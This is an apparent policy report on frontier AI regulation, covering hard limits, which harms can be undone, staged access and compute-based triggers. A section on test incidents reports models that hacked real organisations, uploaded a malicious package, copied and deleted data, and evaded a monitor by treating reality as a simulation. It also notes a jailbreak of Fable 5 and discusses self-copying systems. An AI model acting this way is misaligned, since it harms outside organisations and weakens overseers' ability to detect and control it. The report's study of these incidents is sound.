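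If the regulator learns quickly, it can soon raise a hard limit for a safe technology, so little is lost. If it learns slowly, the alternatives can go extremely badly. Even a regulator that weighed all the possibilities by their likelihood, instead of preparing for the worst, would choose a hard limit if it was uncertain enough about developers and the technology could advance far enough.

The second reason is convincing only if the possible losses grow much faster than the possible gains as the technology advances. That may be true of a technology that could cause a pandemic, but the savings agent can lose no more than the money its customers give it access to, so the ordinary combination of testing and liability is probably enough for it.

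The argument also supports having a limit much more strongly than it supports any particular limit. The regulator sets the limit using its own estimate of the danger, so two regulators could follow the theory correctly and still set very different limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

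A regulator that learns nothing would never move its limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that holding up progress for ever would be "a different kind of tragedy", so the policy works well only if the regulator has good sources of evidence. For a new medicine, the regulator can rely largely on trials, provided it checks that companies report them honestly. AI is harder because experts disagree even about what tests can reveal, so regulators may have to pay for their own research.

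In 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The absence of significant harm is the weaker reason, since in the example above two quiet years reduced the risk only from 10% to 6.4%. Lessons from studying the systems could justify a larger reduction if they showed why a disaster was unlikely.

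## Which harms from frontier AI can be undone

Withdrawing a product ends the harm only if doing so removes the cause. With frontier AI, a government might want to reverse four things: people's access to a model, their possession of its weights, the knowledge they gained from it, and the damage they did with it. Reversing one often leaves the others unchanged. For example, a developer can close a fraudster's account in minutes, but that doesn't return the victims' money.

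### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can withdraw access quickly. Anthropic withdrew access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing it. On 12 June, the company received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using the model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

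The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It then trained a filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and access returned the next day.

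The order may have been a mistake, but if so, everyone could recover from it in under three weeks. A government that can restore access this easily can reasonably act on fairly weak evidence, as long as it doesn't do so often enough to make businesses give up on the product.

A developer that controls access to a model can also take smaller measures, such as banning one user or filtering one kind of request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, including fraud, cyberattacks and biological misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access, so a developer can't apply them to every copy of a model once its weights are public.

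A model's size limits who can run a private copy. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A government could therefore pressure the companies that rent out suitable machines. This would stop some amateurs, but probably not a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

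Developers of open-weight models have to put their safeguards into the weights themselves. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights. It offered the model on its own servers in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

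Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared versions of the model on an in-house test using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to make each program run code of an attacker's choosing.

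*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

The data cuts doubled the failure rate, but attackers can often choose among several flaws. If success on one flaw were independent of success on another, the released model would succeed on at least one of any two flaws 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the version without the cuts. Removing data has an advantage over a filter because it affects every copy of the model. But someone with enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot can't recall the model if it decides that an 81% success rate was too high.

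Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro's weights don't extend what the best models can do, because the model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But the public versions of those closed models come with filters and monitoring, which weakens the first argument. The relevant comparison is with how much help an attacker can get from a closed model with its safeguards on.

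American and British government testers examined the older K3 after Moonshot had launched it on its own servers but before the company published the weights. NIST, the US standards agency, published the assessment. According to TechInformed, K3 took full control in none of 41 tasks involving the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

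That interval is the last time a bad test result can stop a model's weights from spreading. K3's later development also suggests that testing the current version isn't enough. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so a decision to publish K3 because it solved only a third of the tasks would also release the starting point for a model that solved 90.5%. Few outsiders have Moonshot's skill and computing power, but a regulator would need to ask what a capable group could make from the weights.

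### Knowledge and damage in five cases

Nobody can make people forget what a model has taught them, but it is sometimes possible to make the knowledge useless.

Chatbot-assisted fraud is the easiest of these harms to undo. Suppose a gang uses a hosted chatbot to write messages that seem to come from a victim's bank. The developer can ban the gang, and the scripts it keeps give it little advantage because it could have written similar ones by hand. Banks can refund many of the losses. The number of victims grows roughly in proportion to the number of fraudsters, so limiting the number of users limits the harm. Models can also help stop fraud. Anthropic reports that one bank used the company's Claude Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

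Once an attack on widely used software has been published, switching off the model that found the flaw does almost nothing to limit the harm. The software's maintainers have to write a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. The patch stops the attack on updated machines, but it can't retrieve data that attackers have already copied. A single person can find and publish the attack, so the damage depends much more on how many people run the flawed software than on how many use the model.

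If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, very little can be undone. The developer can close the user's account, but the user keeps the instructions, and no remedy can reach millions of people overnight the way a software patch can. Vaccines and treatments might eventually reduce the danger, but they would not reverse any deaths that had already occurred.

Stolen weights have much the same effect as published ones, except that the thief may keep them secret. The developer can still withdraw the model from its customers, but not from the thief. Police might seize a copy, but they could never be sure it was the only one. The damage depends on what the thief does with the model.

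A system that acts outside its operators' control could fall anywhere between these cases. If it runs only on the operators' computers, they can stop it as soon as they notice, although they may still have to repair what it did elsewhere. If it has copied its own weights to other machines, they face the same problem as after a theft, except that the copy might keep acting without a person running it.

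### Staged access in practice

In staged access, a developer releases a model to selected users before releasing it generally. The hope is that the developer will learn from this early use, or that defenders will prepare, while the developer can still withdraw access.

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published a version about a twelfth of the size. Larger versions followed in May and August, while a few research organisations studied the full model. OpenAI published the full weights in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then two other researchers had trained and published an imitation of the same size. The delay gave people time to study how to detect machine-written text, but OpenAI could not have taken back any of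 the versions it published.

#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept more control in Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the partners used a hosted model. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use.

The partners learned that the model could find flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had been missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

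Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. According to the company's figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic knew of patches for only 6% of the flaws of any severity that it had reported to open-source projects by 22 May. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should have risen later. But until a maintainer fixes a flaw, the report describing it is dangerous knowledge, and withdrawing access to the model does not remove that danger.

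The restrictions on access also failed. A few members of a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the project, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used earlier leaks to guess where the model was, Fortune (2026) reported. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but still had access two weeks later. Because the group was using the hosted model, Anthropic could still cut off its access, which would have been impossible if the group had stolen the weights.

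In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and repeated that its own safeguards were not yet strong enough for a general release (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has safeguards that Anthropic called its strongest ever.

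The two statements are consistent if the safeguards block the dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, UK AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. But Anthropic itself decided they were good enough, and in a voluntary scheme nobody else has to agree before the next stage begins.

Other developers have adopted staged access. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company said it would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single list of partners with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

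Staged access gives defenders only a short head start. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's finding that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Staged access therefore helps only if maintainers can fix most of the serious flaws within about six months.

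#### Withholding the methods

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to research findings rather than to a model. According to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, while testing unreleased models each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

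The remedy is to replace the cryptography with newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. On 2 December the US government urged a faster move to those standards. The two companies had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

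In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. It is sensible to publish results that endanger nobody and withhold those that might cause harm, and security researchers already treat ordinary software flaws in much the same way. But they usually allow about 90 days for a patch, whereas changing the internet's cryptography takes years.

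OpenAI and Anthropic announced their cryptography research but withheld the methods, so outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes that assurance as a strong sign that no disaster is imminent. Other laboratories also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Staying silent would still have been worse, because people have little reason to replace cryptography they think is sound.

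### Did the tests stay contained?

Testing before release limits the damage only if the test itself does no serious harm to outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which the company's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had to solve hacking exercises with fictional targets and had been told there was no internet connection, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left one open.

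In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

Other organisations had similar problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later concluded it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that UK AISI disclosed in August, in which AISI's testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and the model took unauthorised actions there.

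Anthropic first attributed its incidents mainly to the faulty setup, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In its September assessment, it put more of the blame on the models. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

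One could reasonably reply that the damage was limited and Anthropic found the faults. Its models stuck to their assigned exercises, didn't coordinate with other models and didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic told the affected organisations and gave METR, an outside evaluation group, wide access to investigate. It also found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. On this view, the tests served their purpose by exposing a weakness that the developer could then work on.

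The reply is more convincing about the damage than about its discovery, and a developer can't quickly reverse harm it doesn't know about. One of the incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the incident, and the company later searched 481 million. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the system to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

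The damage was also limited partly because the exercises were modest. In each, the model had to retrieve secret text. The number of testers would not have limited the damage from a more dangerous task. Anthropic believes properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented its four incidents, and a regulator could send someone to check the isolation before a test begins.

### The cases compared

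The table lists harms roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. A small public trial offers little protection against harms that do not grow in proportion to the number of users, as the worked example of irreversible harm showed.

| Case | Access to the model | Possession of the weights | Knowledge produced | Damage in the world | Does harm grow with the number of users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
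| Fraud with a hosted chatbot | The developer can ban the fraudster | Stays with the developer | Worth little | Mostly money, which banks can often refund | Yes, roughly in proportion |
| System out of control on its operators' own computers | The operators can stop it once they notice | Stays with the operators | May include copied data and passwords | Depends on which outside systems it reached | Not necessarily; one test run can be enough |
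| Published attack on widely used software | Withdrawal comes too late | Makes little difference once the attack is public | Useless against machines with the patch | Partly repairable, but copied data stay copied | Little; it grows with the number of people running the software |
| Stolen weights | The developer can't cut off the thief | Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy | Whatever the thief gets from the model | Depends on how the thief uses it | It depends on the thief, not on the number of customers |
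| System that has copied itself elsewhere | The operators can stop only their own copy | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy | Whatever the copies find out | Could continue until someone finds every copy | No; one escape is enough |
| Help with a biological weapon | Withdrawal comes too late | With open weights, others can seek the same help | No quick way to make it useless | Deaths are permanent | The chance of an attack grows, but the size of each attack doesn't |

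## Three views of what governments should do first

Governments have to choose a starting point before anyone knows how often frontier AI will cause irreversible harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would let developers proceed and would use the law against specific abuses. Winter and Bullock would also avoid heavy rules for now, but would spend a lot on preparing to write them. In their 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and his co-authors suggested that developers might need a licence for the most capable models.

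### Permissionless innovation

In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer describes the precautionary alternative to his view as a "mother, may I" approach. He believes experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, according to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. The argument has four main premises:

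- Early rules are badly aimed, because nobody can foresee which uses will matter.
- Bad rules are hard to remove.
- Existing law already covers most misuse, and Congress can fill any gap with a narrow law.
- A country that regulates heavily will fall behind its rivals.

One view is that governments should permit AI by default and act against particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, is a narrow law against publishing intimate images online without consent, including AI-generated ones.

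To support the second premise, R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and updated another 17% only once. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because an unamended rule may still work well.

Thierer has often defended this view against the government in 2026. In June he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). In September he opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

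But supporters of light regulation do want one large new law, a national framework for AI. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first half of 2025, and Thierer told a House subcommittee that September that Congress should promptly adopt a national framework. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, also prefers a federal baseline to 50 competing regimes.

A law that blocks state rules could be as hard to remove as any other. Winter and Bullock make this objection to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they think it would be unlikely to reverse a broad moratorium or follow it with federal rules. If laws are hard to change, permissive laws call for caution too. The internet's liability shield, for example, lasted 22 years before Congress first narrowed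 it.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They start from four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building a competent regulator takes years, so it can't wait until the technology arrives.

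They conclude that governments should avoid burdensome rules now and spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on being able to act later.

Most of the measures are modest. An abandoned Biden-era proposal would have made about five companies report their safety tests and security measures to the government, which Winter and Bullock compare to sending one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would protect employees who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken, since releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal. They would also pay government experts more, create a reserve of private experts for emergencies, and help companies guard their models' weights against foreign spies. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as its American counterpart receives.

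Winter and Bullock argue that this spending would be worthwhile even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it, because the stakes are so high. Their argument is convincing for money but less so for experts and political attention, which are scarce, so using them on a useless measure leaves less for a useful one.

Critics worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that information and staff are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that officials could turn such powers against a company they dislike. That is a good reason to leave them out, but the omission weakens the plan when there is little warning. An agency with excellent staff might learn that a model is dangerous and still lack the power to stop its release.

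People who disagree about much else support this approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner favours the centre's voluntary tests as an alternative to licensing.

### Licensing

Anderljung and his co-authors gave three reasons why frontier AI needs its own rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a model after release, and capabilities spread quickly to other developers. They also thought companies' voluntary efforts would not be enough. They therefore proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and government enforcement. One possible means of enforcement was to require licences for deploying or even developing frontier models.

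A licensing system can begin with few detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, closely supervising how developers follow them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. For example, a principle might require developers to keep their model weights secure. Each developer would explain its precautions, and the regulator would judge whether they were adequate. Once the regulator had seen which precautions worked, it could require them of all developers.

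Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that more specific rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. Their proposal partly addresses Thierer's complaint that early rules are poorly targeted, though it gives officials more discretion than he would like.

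The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require testing before release, is the closest thing in Congress to a licensing proposal. Winter and Bullock say people treat it as a messaging bill with no serious chance of passing. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further than licensing, because under licensing a regulator could still approve a system that met its conditions.

The executive branch has come closer to licensing in practice. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests of frontier models, and a White House accord in September added more voluntary commitments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the tests became preapproval in effect, because after the order the government intervened against Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Supporters of licensing should find informal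 preapproval unsatisfying too, because developers can't prepare for approval without knowing the conditions in advance.

### Do strict rules stick?

Thierer, Winter and Bullock all rely partly on the premise that strict rules outlast their usefulness. Genetic engineering is the best-known counterexample. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions.

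The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued strict guidelines in 1976 that banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment. Researchers then tested the danger directly. In one experiment, they fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected. Within three years the NIH began relaxing the guidelines substantially, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions.

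Nuclear power is the usual example on the other side. Winter and Bullock write that regulation made nuclear energy expensive, and that cheap nuclear energy could probably have saved hundreds of thousands of people killed by air pollution. But regulation was only one cause of the expense. Interest rates rose, construction became less productive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

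Nuclear power is also a poor example of early rules that stuck. The US government spent the industry's first two decades promoting it, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. Many of the expensive requirements came in the 1970s and after Three Mile Island, when dozens of reactors were under construction and builders had to redo finished work. The case suggests that late rules can persist and be especially costly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to wait to regulate.

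Several differences help explain why the NIH relaxed its rules so much sooner:

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Who could relax the rules? | The NIH, by revising its own guidelines | A safety agency bound by statutes, hearings and court rulings |
| How quickly did evidence arrive? | Within months, from cheap experiments | Over decades, because reactors were few and serious accidents rare |
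| Who pressed for change? | Respected scientists, some of whom advised the NIH | An industry that much of the public distrusted |
| Was there a famous accident? | No | Yes, in 1979 |

Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none, so the NIH stayed free to revise its guidelines. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that still requires permits for this research. Cambridge nevertheless became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so a rule can last for half a century without doing much damage if it is easy to comply with.

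Researchers can run many tests of frontier AI quickly, as with recombinant DNA. But the worst accidents would be rare, as with nuclear power, so a run of good results may not reassure a cautious regulator. Congress can make rules easier to relax by letting an agency revise the detailed requirements itself. It can do much less about a disaster, which would make it hard for any agency to relax its rules.

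### Would development move abroad?

Senator Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act, has said it would be "profoundly bad" for the world if China dominated AI. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term danger, since research would continue in authoritarian states. This argument combines the claim that strict rules drive developers abroad with the claim that rivals overtake a country that restrains itself.

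Some movement abroad doesn't make a rule useless. Suppose a safety rule halves the danger from every project that stays, while projects that leave become twice as dangerous because they escape oversight. If a share *m* of projects leaves, the total danger is 0.5(1 − *m*) + 2*m* times what it was before. The rule still reduces the danger as long as fewer than a third of the projects leave. If leaving makes a project no more dangerous than it was, the rule helps unless they all go. (The figures are invented, and they leave out lost income and military advantage.)

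There is little direct evidence on how many AI developers would leave. *AI regulation* models companies that may comply, evade the rules or leave, and some places that keep their rules weak in return for a share of the profits. Companies may instead apply the strictest country's standard everywhere, because making several versions of a product is expensive. ProMarket calls this the "Brussels effect". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the likelihood of an international race to weaken regulation as an open research question.

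Experience with other technologies suggests that whether strict rules drive a company abroad depends on what it would give up by leaving. Sites that carried sex advertising moved abroad after FOSTA, and they needed little more than a server. Zipline started operating in Rwanda but remained a Californian company and later expanded in the United States. The big American platforms accepted Europe's stricter liability rule because they wanted European customers. Frontier developers look more like those platforms, because they depend on large data centres, scarce staff and rich markets.

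Companies can also stay in a market but offer fewer products there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its AI models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Wooster (2026), in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, reports that Meta had put 590,000 hours of engineers' time into work that did nothing to advance its technology. That is over 300 engineers working for a year, a substantial loss, though Meta could spare them. Smaller companies may suffer more from a law's reputation than from its content. An expert quoted in World Finance's *The global race for AI regulation* says the AI Act is not particularly strict, but many investors treat it as an added risk.

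Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch, although the claim about rivals often assumes that China doesn't regulate AI. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they are no model for safety, but Chinese developers have remained competitive under them. A July 2026 essay in Lawfare accepts that heavy-handed rules can slow a field and protect established companies, but disputes that all domestic regulation amounts to unilateral disarmament.

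Technology companies also have an interest in exaggerating the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Such warnings can still be true, but they need independent evidence.

#### When restraint depends on the rival

An essay in Fortune (2026) compares competition over AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose two countries get 4 each if both restrain AI development and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Restraint is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Much of the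 disagreement about China is about whether a country would gain more from leading alone than from joint restraint.

Another Lawfare essay argues that a temporary lead would bring little benefit, because military competition between the United States and China has no end point. That would make the situation more like a stag hunt, provided each side could check what the other was doing.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a similar problem among companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In their model, once the market passes a certain size, companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Consolidation, resource limits and ways for companies to commit to caution can improve the outcome in some circumstances. Lian and Schaab examine competition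 between countries in *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition*, an unpublished 2026 manuscript. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it for the point that each country's incentive to regulate depends on what the others do.

### The facts in dispute

People who share the same values could still choose different policies because they expect different amounts of warning. Suppose an unprepared government needs 30 months to pass a law and enforce it, while a prepared agency that already has the legal power needs six. A licensing body can simply withhold approval. (These figures are also invented.)

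| Warning before a dangerous release | Unprepared government | Prepared agency | Licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | In time | In time | In time |
| 1 year | 18 months late | In time | In time |
| 2 months | 28 months late | 4 months late | In time, if it recognises the danger |

One measure of warning time is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI's latest estimate for cyber tasks was four to seven months, so a government that first saw a dangerous ability in a closed model would have about that long before anyone could download a similar model. A prepared agency might just manage to respond in that time. The Fable 5 order shows that a government can act within days when it already has the power to do so.

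Regulatory competence matters most for licensing, because a licensing body that can't recognise a dangerous model will approve it, and may also block safe ones. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, says regulators rarely get meaningful access to developers' data or design decisions. Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence would give regulators the power to demand that access. Governments could test their competence before relying on it by having their experts examine models before release, record the problems they expect, and compare those predictions with what happens afterwards.

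People who agree about competence may still disagree about the risk of irreversible harm. Thierer's approach relies on courts and legislators correcting abuses after they occur, which works for fraud but not for a pandemic. Supporters of licensing give more weight to harms that nobody can correct. Winter and Bullock are less sure that such harms favour restriction, because powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. That possibility is a good reason not to ban AI research altogether, but a weaker reason not to delay one model for a few months, unless the disaster the model could prevent is likely to happen in that time.

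*Artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, argues that uncertainty and possible irreversibility make fixed rules written in advance ineffective, and recommends sandboxes and staged deployment instead. This is sensible if early mistakes are small enough to learn from. If the first serious mistake could kill many people, the regulator would need at least one fixed rule from the start, a ban on releasing models that dangerous without approval.

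Thierer's own test could lead to stricter rules in some areas. AI models have already found thousands of serious software flaws, so cyberattacks arguably count as a concrete, near-term threat. Someone who accepts his test could support requiring approval for models with exceptional hacking ability and still oppose a general licence for frontier AI. Thierer would probably prefer to punish the attackers, but that works poorly against criminals abroad or foreign intelligence services.

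## How to specify a trigger for tighter rules

A government that plans to tighten its rules later has to specify the trigger in advance. A trigger is an observable condition that causes a stated change in the rules, and its threshold is the measured value that sets off the change.

For the London savings agent, "tighten the limits if the agent becomes unreliable" is not a trigger, because the company and the regulator could argue for months about what counts as unreliable. A complete trigger would state:

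- the quantity measured, such as the share of transfers that go to the wrong place
- the threshold, such as one transfer in 50,000 in any month
- who measures it and how often, such as the company every week and an outside auditor every month
- the required action, such as cutting the daily limit from £2,000 to £200
- the deadline, such as 48 hours
- what applies if nobody acts, such as the lower limit taking effect automatically
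- how the restriction ends, such as after three months with fewer than one error in 100,000 transfers

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for shared limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate. One suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. But the exact threshold is still undecided, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), so no government could use the proposal as a trigger yet.

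### Training computation

The EU and California both count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act's duties for the largest models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

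California's SB 53 applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

There were good reasons to use computation as the trigger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that training the largest models took scarce chips and enormous amounts of energy, so regulators could see which companies were doing it. Developers could also roughly predict a model's performance from the computation and data they planned to use. A developer also knows before training begins whether the rule will apply, which is earlier than with any other kind of trigger.

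Computation has since become a weaker proxy for danger, partly because models need less of it to reach a given level of capability. The amount needed has fallen by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ roughly seven months to two years from now, and a model with that capability could fall below both thresholds.

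Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none of their thresholds counts this computation. Suppose a model writes a working attack program in 1% of its attempts, and a computer can check which attempts work. With 300 attempts, the model has a 95% chance of at least one success, without any more training.

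A third way around the threshold is to build on an existing model. Further training for a particular purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would stay below the EU's threshold after 1% more computation, whatever it learned from the extra training.

A fixed threshold catches more and more models that are far from the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Raising the threshold would exempt more harmless models, but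 also more small, efficient models that are dangerous.

The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, though in April it had not committed to doing so. California's legislators gave up this flexibility. According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027.

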